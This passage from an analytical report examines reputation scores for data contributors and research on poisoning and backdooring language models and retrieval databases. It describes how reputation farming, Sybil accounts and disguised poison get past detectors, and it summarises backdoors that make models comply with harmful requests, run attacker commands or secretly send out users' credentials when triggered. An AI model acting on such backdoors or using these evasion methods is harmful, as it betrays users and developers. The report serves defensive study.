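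Even these gains are optimistic, because Jagabathula and colleagues tried every number of removals from one to ten and reported the best result for each case. An operator without the true answers could not tell which number was best. Across all ten numbers, removal lowered accuracy in about 30% of cases.

The removed workers included some who gave nearly every item the same label and some whose labels had no relation to the truth. Others were accurate on only one kind of item, such as positive tweets, which might just reflect a different opinion of what counts as positive. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that the penalties find low-quality work, but little evidence about poisoning.

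Removing hostile workers can increase errors. In the 2014 simulations, about 30 of 100 workers were hostile, and the operator removed the 15 workers with the highest penalties. When the hostile workers always lied and labelled many items, removal reduced errors by 15.6% under majority voting but increased them by 49.4% under the Dawid–Skene loop. The loop was reversing the liars' answers, so removing them discarded useful information. Only 59.4% of the workers removed in this case were hostile, compared with 92.5% when the liars labelled few items.

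### Workers who use the same chatbot

All these methods work best when workers make independent mistakes, but workers who get their answers from the same chatbot share its mistakes. Suppose five people label yes-or-no items. Three paste in answers from the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time. The other two do the work themselves and are right 90% of the time.

The chatbot's answer always wins the majority vote, so the workers who use it always agree with the consensus. Each of the other two workers agrees with it on only 74% of items (the worker and the chatbot are both right on 72% and both wrong on 2%). After 100 items, the Beta scores are 0.99 for the chatbot users and 0.74 for the other two, so a threshold of 0.9 would exclude the two best workers.

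The problem remains when workers use different chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better chatbots may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to find by comparing workers' answers.

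In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures how much information is lost to shared errors. It tested 15 small models on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' answers. With a correlation of ρ, n estimates are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Thirty estimates were therefore worth 1.65, and adding more could never raise that above 1.7. An operator who treated 30 such answers as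 independent would be far too confident in the result. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) studies more broadly whether the probabilities from majority voting and Dawid–Skene match how often the labels are right.

*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) examines a possible remedy in which the operator asks a reference model the same questions and gives workers credit only for agreement that the model's answers do not explain. This assumes that a cheating worker's answers reveal nothing about other workers' answers beyond what the reference model's answers already reveal. In the paper's tests, the assumption generally failed when the worker used a different model from the operator's. The operator would therefore have to guess which chatbots the workers use.

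Another approach, peer prediction, scores answers by how well they help predict other participants' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to language models and proves that it penalises a lone deceiver, but the theorems do not cover collusion. Workers who use the same chatbot give matching answers, as colluding workers would, even without coordinating.

Similar scores can also be used for machine evaluators. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) proposes adjusting trust in each evaluator according to how far its scores deviate from the others'. If most evaluators relied on similar models, this rule would probably favour that majority too.

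### Agreement requires overlapping work

Assigning several workers to each item provides protection even without reputation scores. Suppose a platform assigns five random workers to each item and takes the majority label, and an attacker controls 10% of the accounts. The attacker will have a majority on only about 0.86% of items, so the platform would have to process about 29,000 items before the attacker controlled 250 labels. If the attacker had 2% of the accounts, that number would rise to about 3.2 million.

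Every vote counts equally here, so a patient attacker gains nothing by building a good record. Reputation weights can remove this protection. In the first example, A's record gave A enough weight to outvote two other workers, and an attacker with the same record could outvote them too.

The protection is expensive because the platform pays for five labels per item. Estimating reliability also requires each worker to label enough items, so Jagabathula and colleagues excluded workers with fewer than three labels from their 2017 tests. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* notes that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, come and go too quickly to track individually.

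Free-form contributions seldom overlap. Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018) note in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* that researchers usually define consistency as the similarity between different workers' outputs for the same input. This definition suits small tasks such as tagging a picture, but if ten people each write a question for a chatbot, the operator wants ten different questions.

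The operator could have several people grade each contribution, as in the method of Steinhardt and colleagues. But agreement among the graders would measure their own reliability, not the writer's.

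## Simulations in which contributor scores price or select data

Contributors whose work does not overlap cannot be scored by agreement. Researchers have tried scoring them by buyers' reviews, by credentials, and by the effect of their data on a model, mostly in simulations.

### A market in factory data

*Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets*, by Yamamoto and Hayashi, simulates 2,000 sellers and 2,000 buyers of manufacturing data over 120 months. Each dataset has four quality scores between 0 and 1, for accuracy, coverage, freshness and compliance with rules. Sellers choose among four business strategies that differ in price and quality, and buyers choose among three ways of comparing offers. Both groups learn from experience which choices work best. After each purchase, the buyer leaves a review between 0 and 1. The reputation system combines a seller's reviews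 into a score that influences later buyers.

Yamamoto and Hayashi compared five markets that used reputation scores with one that did not. One of the scoring systems averages reviews and gives recent ones more weight. PageRank, originally Google's method for ranking web pages, ranks sellers by their links to buyers. PowerTrust gives extra weight to the most trusted buyers, and PeerTrust weights each review by its age, the buyer's standing and the quality of the data sold.

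The fifth system is a variant of the Beta score. A review of 0.8 adds 0.8 to a count of good reports, A, and 0.2 to a count of bad ones, D. The score is

score = ½ × [m + c × m + ½ × (1 − c)]

where m = A / (A + D) is the average review and c = (A + D) / (A + D + 2) measures how much evidence there is. If both counts start at zero, the last two terms add up to the ordinary Beta score, so the formula gives the midpoint between that score and the average review. One review of 0.8 produces a score of 0.70, and 20 such reviews produce 0.79. The ordinary Beta score would be 0.60 and 0.77, so this variant is less cautious about newcomers.

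All five reputation systems slightly lowered the average quality of the data traded, compared with a market without scores. PageRank lowered it most, because sales went mainly to a few dominant sellers whose data was not consistently good. But the market without scores had the lowest combined earnings for sellers, marketplace and operator. Yamamoto and Hayashi conclude that reputation systems let sellers make money from a good reputation instead of competing on price alone.

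These results show little about whether reputation can catch bad data, because buyers in the comparison market, which had no scores, could see a dataset's quality before buying and chose by quality and price. The simulation therefore compares reputation with free and accurate inspection, and a developer who could inspect every item that well would not need contributor scores. Yamamoto and Hayashi themselves point out that buyers in real data markets cannot verify the contents before paying. Wu and Konstantinidis describe buyers with partial information, who read the seller's documentation and often ask for a sample.

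The simulated buyers also gave reputation more weight than quality, 0.68 compared with 0.31, so a lead of 0.1 in reputation outweighs a lead of 0.2 in quality. Yamamoto and Hayashi estimated these weights from the behaviour of 500 users of Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, treating votes for datasets as purchases. Reviews depend on the buyer's overall satisfaction, which includes the seller's existing reputation. With these weights, a seller whose reputation is 0.1 higher gets a review about 0.05 higher for the same data, unless the review is already at its maximum.

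One of the sellers' strategies may also have lowered quality. Yamamoto and Hayashi describe "trust-oriented" sellers as emphasising accuracy and compliance, but they set these sellers' average accuracy (0.50) and compliance (0.60) the lowest of the four groups. If reputation scores made this strategy more profitable, that alone would have lowered average quality.

Yamamoto and Hayashi then built a hybrid, Beta-PT, which adds a Beta-style confidence factor to PeerTrust. It weights each review by

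recency × buyer's standing × quality of the data × (A + D) / (A + D + 4)

The recency factor halves every 25 months. The last factor is 0.2 after one review, 0.5 after four and 0.9 after 36, so a seller's early reviews have little effect. A cap limits the influence of buyers who review very often. Beta-PT matched prices to quality better than any of the five existing systems, and sales were less concentrated than under PeerTrust. But the formula uses the true accuracy and compliance of the data, which a real operator would first have to measure.

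The simulation included no deceptive sellers. Yamamoto and Hayashi left hostile participants and buyers who never write reviews to future work. They did not test how much the results depend on their settings.

A score can determine what contributors earn as well as what they sell. In *MURIM* (2025), a design for federated learning, the server divides rewards among participants using a reputation score. The score reflects how quickly participants respond and how consistently they protect privacy, so it would not by itself distinguish good data from bad.

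### Weighting samples by their source

Zahn and colleagues use reputation to choose the training data itself. Their method, ANML, gives each sample a weight:

weight = q × v × r × T

All four factors lie between 0 and 1. The first, q, is the Krum score, which depends on the sample's gradient, the change the sample would make to the model in training. The second, v, reflects whether anyone has verified the data. It is 0.20 to 0.30 if only the contributor vouches for the data and 0.80 to 0.90 if the data comes from a peer-reviewed publication. The third, r, is the contributor's reputation. The fourth, T, falls with the age of the data, halving about every seven years for machine-learning research and every 700 years for mathematics.

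Because the factors multiply, differences in credentials have a large effect. If the other factors are equal, a sample with v and r both at 0.8 gets 43 times the weight of one with v at 0.1 and r at 0.15, and more than six times the weight of an unverified sample from an honest newcomer, with v at 0.25 and r at 0.4.

The tests used five public datasets, covering 178 wines, 569 breast-cancer cases, 1,797 handwritten digits, 20,000 records of forest cover and 32,561 census records. All are far smaller than a language model's training set. On the wine data, with 30% of the labels wrong, a model trained on all the data had an error rate of 26.0%. Filtering by gradients alone reduced it to 12.4%, adding verification reduced it to 7.6%, and adding reputation reduced it to 4.6%. Adding the samples' age raised it to 5.5%, since they had no meaningful dates.

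Zahn and colleagues recommend a blended version that averages a weight based on q with a weight based on v × r instead of multiplying everything. On the digits, it cut the error rate from 27.3% without a filter to 7.8%. The error rate fell much less on the two largest datasets, from 29.3% to 28.8% on forest cover and from 18.9% to 17.3% on the census records.

Zahn and colleagues assigned the reputations in these tests rather than having contributors earn them. They drew each score at random from a range that depended on whether the contributor was good or bad. In the main scenario, half of the good contributors had reputations between 0.65 and 0.85, while three quarters of the bad ones had low reputations. This makes some of the results less impressive than they look. In one test, ANML excluded every hostile sample while Krum kept 31% of them, but Zahn and colleagues had given all the attackers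 low scores.

The experiments therefore measure the benefit of an accurate score but don't test whether feedback can produce one. Zahn and colleagues assume that scientific credentials correlate with true quality at 0.6 to 0.8, above the roughly 0.5 that the multiplicative version needed to break even. The experiments don't show how strongly a Beta score built from reviewers' verdicts would correlate with true quality.

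### Pooling evidence from one contributor

ANML's strongest argument for judging contributors comes from a test in which ten workers, four of them hostile, shared the handwritten digits. Obvious errors shifted a label by five, so that a 2 became a 7, while subtle errors swapped it for the label of a similar-looking class. Zahn and colleagues compared a method that judged each sample separately with one that pooled the evidence from everything a worker had sent.

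| Type of error | Improvement from judging samples | Improvement from judging contributors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All obvious | 57.5% | 74.3% | 1.3 |
| Half subtle | 51.2% | 80.8% | 1.6 |
| All subtle | 16.7% | 87.8% | 5.3 |

Judging contributors helped most when individual samples were hardest to judge, which is the case reputation scores are meant for. But 40% of the workers were hostile and 40% of the data was corrupt, so the hostile workers apparently sent only bad data.

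The advantage of scoring workers rather than single samples depends heavily on what share of a bad worker's samples are bad. When all the errors were subtle, the correlation between a sample's rank by training loss and whether it was bad was only 0.31. With 40% of samples bad, that correlation means the average bad sample is about two thirds of a standard deviation from the average good one, far too little to judge a single sample by. But if all 100 of a worker's samples are bad, their average is almost seven standard errors from the average expected of an honest worker, so the worker stands out clearly. If only five of the 100 are bad, the gap shrinks to a third of a standard error and the worker looks honest.

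### Attackers with good credentials

Zahn and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 40% of the attackers had higher verification and reputation scores than a typical honest contributor. The blended version then made 13.6% more errors on average than Krum alone. The increase was 22.9% on the wine data and 4.3% on the breast-cancer data, with wide variation between trials.

To prevent such losses, the more cautious version of ANML has a fallback rule. The developer multiplies v by r for every sample. If even the lowest product is above 0.35, the developer concludes that there is probably no attack and trains on all the data with equal weight. Otherwise, the developer calculates the correlation between these products and the gradient scores. If the correlation is above 0.3, the developer uses the blended weights; if not, the developer ignores the credentials and filters with Krum alone.

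Zahn and colleagues tested this rule on the wine data, with attackers supplying 30% of the samples. Some attackers faked their credentials, some disguised their gradients, and some did both. To disguise a gradient, an attacker changed the label to that of a similar class and moved the sample's features towards that class. The table shows the resulting error rates.

| Attack | No filter | Krum alone | Blended | With fallback rule | Correlation between credentials and gradient scores |
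|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels only | 29.1% | 9.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.700 |
| Faked credentials | 29.1% | 9.3% | 20.5% | 9.3% | −0.175 |
| Disguised gradients | 26.1% | 9.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.675 |
| Both | 26.1% | 9.0% | 15.4% | 9.0% | −0.022 |

The rule did what it was designed to do. Whenever attackers faked credentials, the correlation collapsed and the developer switched to Krum.

The attack was very large, though. In the joint attack, 60% of the attackers had faked credentials, so nearly a fifth of all samples had misleading scores. That was enough to destroy the correlation across the whole dataset. If only one contributor in a thousand had faked credentials, the correlation would have stayed close to 0.7, so the developer would have kept using the blended weights, and the high scores would have given the attacker's samples more weight.

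The disguise also seems to have failed. The correlation fell only from 0.700 to 0.675, but it would have dropped sharply if the disguise had given attackers with low credentials ordinary gradient scores. Krum also still cut the error rate from 26.1% to 9.0%. Switching to Krum would help little against a disguise that fooled it.

A patient attacker might avoid the correlation test. In a closed pool of vetted contributors, everyone's verification score multiplied by their reputation could be above 0.35, including the attacker's, and the developer would then train on all the data without a filter. An open pool would rarely meet this condition, because a newcomer with a reputation of 0.4 would need a verification score of at least 0.88.

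Zahn and colleagues suggest helping newcomers by keeping their reputation at 0.4 or higher for their first ten contributions, but they did not test this. The allowance would also help an attacker who can open accounts freely. With 25 new accounts, the attacker could submit 250 poisoned items at a reputation of 0.4 or higher, no matter how many of them reviewers rejected. Zahn and colleagues also did not test backdoors, which they note might produce different correlations.

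### Beta scores in federated learning

In federated learning, the operator never sees the data and has to judge the model updates instead. The operator gets feedback sooner than someone assembling a dataset does, because each update can be tested before the next round of training.

Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks*, proposed choosing phones and vehicles for training by their reputation. An organisation that wants to train a model counts each participant's good updates, α, and bad ones, β. The basic score is

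score = (1 − u) × α / (α + β) + γ × u

where u is the share of messages that the participant's connection loses and γ is a constant. In Jøsang and Ismail's method, uncertainty shrinks as a record gets longer, but here it depends only on the connection. With a perfect connection, one good update gives a score of 1, the same as a thousand good updates. The full version gives recent updates more weight and includes the opinions of other organisations, which they share through a blockchain. The blockchain makes it hard to change an entry later, but it cannot stop anyone from recording a false one.

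Kang and colleagues included a simple patient attacker in their simulation, a worker that behaved well for six tasks and then sent bad updates 80% of the time. Its reputation fell under all three scoring methods they compared, but six tasks is a very short honest period. Under the plain Beta score, if every bad update were recognised, this worker's score would fall below 0.5 at the 11th task after it turned hostile. After 1,000 honest tasks, it would not do so until the 1,667th.

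*OpenCLAW-Nexus*, by Jia, Xu and colleagues, describes a system with no central operator. Each participant keeps a Beta score for each of the others and updates it after every round, with a forgetting factor of 0.95. The counts of good and bad updates behind each score both start at 1, and these starting values fade along with the old reports. At least three other participants test whether an update makes the model more accurate, each using a different part of a public set of 5,000 test images, and decide by majority vote whether the update was good. An update's influence on the shared model is proportional to its sender's score and amount of data.

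Jia and colleagues ran the system on 1,000 computers in nine regions and used 200 of the computers to train a model to classify small photographs. Without an attack, the model was 77.3% accurate. When 20% of participants sent reversed updates, accuracy fell to 72.6%. FLTrust, which needs a central server with its own trusted data, reached 73.1%, and the best competing method without a central server reached 71.4%. Most of the figures come from single runs, and Jia and colleagues caution against reading much into such small differences.

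Reputation was more useful for choosing reliable participants. In another test, 20% of the candidates were unreliable and sent wrong updates 40% of the time. A round counted as successful if it finished on time and the other participants approved a model that was no worse than before. With random selection, 71.8% of rounds succeeded, compared with about 83% when the system chose by hardware capability and 91.9% when it also considered reputation.

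The scores of honest and unreliable participants separated only after about 50 of the 100 rounds, and until then the method did about as well as ordinary averaging. By the end, honest participants scored above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. The unreliable participants' scores are puzzlingly low, because a score should settle near the participant's success rate. Jia and colleagues estimate that the majority vote is wrong up to 17% of the time, so a participant who sends wrong updates in 40% of rounds should score about 0.57.

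Even with these scores, bad participants keep some influence. If 20% of participants score 0.40 and the rest score 0.85, and the system selects both groups equally often, the low scorers still account for about 10% of the combined update, compared with 20% under equal weights. That may be acceptable if they only add noise, but perhaps not if they are trying to insert a backdoor.

A participant with a long perfect record would have a score close to 1, and each recognised bad update would multiply it by 0.95. After 13 such updates in a row, the score would be 0.51, still slightly above a newcomer's. Jia and colleagues assume that attackers behave the same way throughout. They acknowledge that reputation farming, in which an attacker first builds up a good reputation, would take longer to detect, and they leave its analysis to future work.

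The simulations included Sybil accounts. Participants vote on whether to accept each new version of the model, with votes weighted by reputation. When an attacker added 300 accounts to 1,000 honest ones, 84.2% of the decisions were still correct. The figure was 62.8% when each new account had to solve a computational puzzle before voting, and 47.6% when votes depended on an initial financial stake. The Sybil accounts all had the newcomer score of 0.5. If honest participants score 0.85, the attacker holds 15% of the voting weight, compared with 23% if every vote counted equally. An attacker who first earned 0.85 on every account would get the full 23%. New accounts cannot take part in the most important votes for 100 rounds, but an attacker could wait until that restriction ends.

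The evaluators test only ordinary accuracy, so an update that plants a backdoor could even raise its sender's reputation. Jia and colleagues included backdoor attackers in the experiment but measured only the model's ordinary accuracy, so they did not test whether the backdoors worked.

*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* provides some evidence that backdoor attackers can keep good reputations. It compares scores based on several automatic filters. With the best filter, honest participants scored about 0.68 higher on average than malicious ones, whose scores were close to zero. Under a scheme called AutoDFL, however, when participants held different kinds of data, those who planted stealthy backdoors kept scores of up to about 0.85, as high as the honest scores in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*.

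The method also needs a test with known correct answers. Jia and colleagues limit their claims to tasks such as image classification. For open-ended text, they suggest using a language model as the judge, but say that extending their mathematical guarantee to this case would be difficult.

### Alternating and imitating

Many recent federated designs replace the Beta counts with a moving average. *Secure-CHG* (2026) uses one for participants' long-term reputation, as does *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), which describes a system for sharing information about cyberattacks. In a simulation of that system, all participants started with a score of 1.0, and 20% of them began sending reversed updates in round 10. Their scores were below 0.3 by round 30, while honest participants' scores stayed above 0.85.

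Some attackers then sent honest updates, and their scores partly recovered between rounds 40 and 50. Each new score is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest verdict, so an attacker at 0.3 needs about 15 rounds of perfect behaviour to get back to 0.85. This slows an attacker who alternates between honest and malicious updates, but 15 rounds of honest work may take little effort.

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) tests a reputation score against both alternating attackers and attackers who imitate honest updates. The score combines three measures: whether a participant's updates point in a consistent direction, how far they are from everyone else's, and how regularly the participant takes part. It rises by 0.05 after a good round and falls by 0.15 after a suspicious one. The system excludes participants with very low scores and gives less weight to those in the middle.

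Under this update rule alone, an attacker can keep a steady score by sending three honest updates for every bad one, even if the system catches every bad update. The alternating attacker in the tests was honest 70% of the time, just short of the 75% needed.

Younesi and colleagues also tested how much each part of the system contributed by switching it off. With 30% of participants sending random noise, the complete system was 85.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Accuracy fell to 80.0% without gradual changes to reputation, and to 76.7% without reduced weights for suspicious participants. Using participants' history therefore helped, but less than being able to reduce a participant's weight rather than only accept or reject them.

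Imitation was much harder to detect than alternation. In an attack called ALIE, several attackers estimate how much honest updates vary and send harmful updates that stay within that range. In statistical mimicry, which Younesi and colleagues designed, the attacker sends a mostly honest update each round but always adds a small push in the same direction. The table shows F1 scores for detecting attackers on three image datasets.

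| Attack | MNIST (handwritten digits) | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 0.916 | 0.889 | 0.787 |
| Statistical mimicry | 0.826 | 0.511 | 0.71 |
| ALIE | 0.863 | 0.226 | 0.293 |

A reputation score can add up the clearly wrong-looking updates that an alternating attacker sends, but an attacker who imitates honest updates may never send one. Under ALIE, an attack of this second kind, detection failed on the two harder datasets. The model's average loss, a measure of its errors, rose from 0.46 without an attack to 2.16 on the house numbers, and from 1.49 to 3.85 on the photographs.

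## Experiments on how little poison is needed and how well checks see it

In most of the simulations above, attackers controlled 20% to 40% of the participants or the data. Planting a backdoor in a language model can take a far smaller share, because success often depends on the number of poisoned items rather than their percentage.

### A count instead of a percentage

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models learned from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), and larger models generally got more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. These documents were meant to plant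 a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 means noticeably worse text, and every size of model trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

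A different backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Its success also depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when the researchers varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%.

They also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. These experiments are closer to the situation of a developer who buys data from contributors than the pretraining experiments are, which imitate poison on the open web.

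An attack that needs only a fixed number of bad items defeats a filter that limits their share, because the number let through grows with the dataset. A filter that holds bad items to 0.1% lets through ten in a dataset of 10,000 and 1,000 in a dataset of a million. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If every document in the largest training set were that long, the set would contain about 155 million documents. The same filter would then let through 155,000 bad ones, more than 600 times as many as the backdoor needed.

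Random audits also take more work. In the earlier example, reviewers had to check about 2.4% of the dataset to be fairly sure of finding at least one of 250 poisoned items. Here, that share is 3.7 million documents.

### How far the number generalises

The researchers did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They tried only a few behaviours, and more complicated ones might need more poison. In the German experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

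Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later training on clean data. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, some of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared.

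The backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and the more effective of two triggers, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. With the other trigger, even the largest model reached only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary benchmarks.

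Hu and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so their results can't show whether the amount of poisoned text needed stays constant as the training set grows. But the attack sometimes worked on the largest model when only 0.0005% of the text, or 500,000 tokens, was poisoned. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in the earlier study's 250 documents.

Other behaviours need more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times, with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples, to create an agent that secretly sends out its user's credentials once the date reaches a chosen year. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, and success became common only from about 1,000. The poisoned share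 of the data had no consistent effect. Unlike a contributor, the attacker in this study publishes the model and controls all of its training, but the result still shows that 250 is not a universal threshold. The 90% standard is also demanding, and a backdoor that works a third of the time could still do serious harm.

Honest contributors may make a backdoor harder to notice without making it harder to plant. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 models successfully given this backdoor almost never showed it without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority.

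Some attacks need fewer than 250 items. Furukawa and Oprea studied an attacker who wants the model to reveal other people's questions. Adding 50 poisoned examples to 5,040 ordinary ones had a clear effect. In one model, the share of questions that an outsider could extract almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. The same number of poisoned examples worked about equally well across the dataset sizes they tried.

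*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found an exception to this pattern in poisoning that makes a model favour a particular person, country or religion. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones was as effective as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, so success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. Collecting more honest data would help against this kind of poisoning, as would a filter that limits the poisoned share.

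### How often content checks recognise poison

A small number of poisoned items would matter less if checks caught most of them. Furukawa and Oprea tested such checks on 100 poisoned examples among 5,140. They used three anomaly detectors, which flag text unlike the rest: CVDD (Context Vector Data Description), DATE and SIK (Simplified Isolation Kernel). They ran each detector on the questions alone, the answers alone, and both together, flagging the most unusual 2% each time. They also used a language model to assess every example for relevance, safety, privacy and similar criteria.

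In five of the nine tests, the detector caught no poisoned items. The table shows the best result for each method. Precision is the share of flagged items that were poisoned, and recall, or the detection rate, is the share of poisoned items that the method flagged.

| Method | Text examined | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Answers | 36.9% | 38.8% | 0.378 |
| DATE | Questions | 2.0% | 40.0% | 0.038 |
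| SIK | Answers | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.020 |
| Language-model judge | Both | 1.7% | 4.1% | 0.024 |

DATE's recall is less impressive than it looks because the test was apparently very small. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicates before running the detectors, and the figures are consistent with only five distinct poisoned questions, of which DATE found two.

CVDD's F1 of 0.378 is too low for a filter that judges each item separately, but a reputation score can use weaker evidence, provided that the check flags poisoned items more often than honest ones. The precision and recall imply that CVDD flagged about 39% of the poisoned answers and only 1.3% of the honest ones. After 100 items, a contributor who sent only poison would have a Beta score of about 0.61, compared with 0.98 for an honest contributor.

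The judge flagged about 4.1% of the poisoned examples and 4.6% of the honest ones, so its verdicts don't help identify attackers.

A developer would also have trouble knowing that CVDD on answers was the right choice. Furukawa and Oprea could identify the best of the nine tests because they knew which items were poisoned. They set the detectors to flag 2% of the data because about 2% was poisoned, which a developer would not know either. Even with this detector and an admission threshold of 0.9, an attacker could get 50 poisoned items accepted by contributing about 280 honest ones.

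Draganov and colleagues found that some poisoning survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, and they advise developers to also audit the trained model. One such audit, asking the model direct questions, raised suspicion in every test of the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. It was much less effective when the behaviour appeared only after a trigger.

### Obvious and disguised items

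The same checks work much better when the bad items are not disguised. Draganov and colleagues tested two of their filters, a check for unusual word frequencies and a language-model judge, on a cruder backdoor dataset in which a conspicuous marker word revealed the poison. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) ran a similar comparison with a filter that rejects high-perplexity text, but they studied documents added to a searchable database, not training data. The table shows how much of each kind of material the filters flagged.

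| Filter | Obvious poison | Disguised poison | Clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency (Draganov and colleagues) | 100% | 4.1% to 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Language-model judge (Draganov and colleagues) | 100% | 0.1% to 1.2% | 7.8% |
| Perplexity (Pathak and Sharma) | 100% | 0% | 1% |

The judge flagged clean items several times as often as disguised poison, so a contributor score based on its verdicts would rank the poisoner above honest contributors. Giving the judge a full description of the attack raised its detection rate to at most 5.8%.

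None of the three tests included careless human work, so the obvious poison is only a stand-in for it. The two are alike in that neither involves much effort to fool a reviewer. In the ANML experiments, judging samples one at a time also worked much better on obvious labelling errors than on subtle ones. So the checks probably catch careless work much more often than poisoning. But they may miss a growing share of careless work, because filler written by a chatbot is fluent. In Pathak and Sharma's test, the garbled text had a median perplexity of about 32,000, while the fluent poison scored 33 and normal documents scored 41. A perplexity filter would therefore be unlikely to stop a contributor who pastes in chatbot answers.

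### Checks at the door of a database

Pathak and Sharma's main result concerns retrieval databases, which many chatbots search before they answer, using the documents they find as evidence. Anyone who can add documents to the database can influence the answers without touching the model's training. In Pathak and Sharma's experiment, ten added documents filled all ten places in the search results for a chosen question, and the chatbot repeated the planted claim for 88% of the questions attacked. The number of documents required did not depend on the size of the database.

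They then tested whether any check could stop such documents on arrival. They trained a classifier on thousands of examples, using every relevant measurement they could compute from the documents and a fixed set of test queries. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 4.2% of attacks. It also flagged 3.8% of the honest uploads that most resembled an attack, which were batches of documents on an unusual topic.

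A short proof explains why a better classifier would not help. For any check that sees only this information,

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

The distance on the right side of the inequality measures how much batches of attack documents differ statistically from batches of honest ones. It is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If an attacker can make it close to 0, any check will reject nearly as large a share of honest uploads as of attacks. The inequality also holds for training data, but Pathak and Sharma measured the overlap only for retrieval.

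Pathak and Sharma got around the limit by using data from searches made after the documents arrived. Honest documents on a new topic turn up in many people's searches, while the attack documents turned up almost only for the question they targeted. A detector based on this difference caught every attack at the same 1% false alarm rate. The researchers expect it to do worse when attackers target popular questions or add their documents slowly.

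A database operator can then delete a bad document immediately, but a model developer has to wait longer for comparable evidence and may have to retrain the model.

Pathak and Sharma also mention trust in the source as a way around the limit, because a source's identity is not part of the document. This supports using contributor scores, but only if the scores draw on something other than the content check.

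### Where to set the cut-off

Most detectors produce a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the score at which an item counts as bad. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) shows how much can go wrong in choosing this threshold. Kumar and Sahaym also studied retrieval databases rather than training, but they tested filters that examine documents when a user asks a question.

On one altered set of poisoned documents, the paper's own detector was still good at ranking poisoned documents as more suspicious than clean ones, with an AUC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poison at the cut-off it used. The alteration had lowered the suspicion scores without changing their order much, so almost all the poisoned documents scored below the cut-off. A lower cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of clean documents would have missed only 32.1% of the poison.

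The AUC is the same at both cut-offs, but the choice between them would decide whether a contributor score works. In the dilution formula with a score threshold of 0.9, the cut-off with a 1.4% detection rate never lowers the score enough to exclude anyone. With the other cut-off, a contributor with 1,000 earlier items, 5% of them wrongly flagged, would fall below the threshold at the 85th poisoned item, after about 27 had got through.

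Published results often leave out what a developer needs to make this choice. Of 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 did not report the false alarm rate at the cut-off in use. At least eight used poison with the same obvious giveaway. When Kumar and Sahaym removed it, the share of poison that one published filter missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. Detection rates from such benchmarks are probably too high to use as estimates of how a score would perform.

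### What missed poison does to a score

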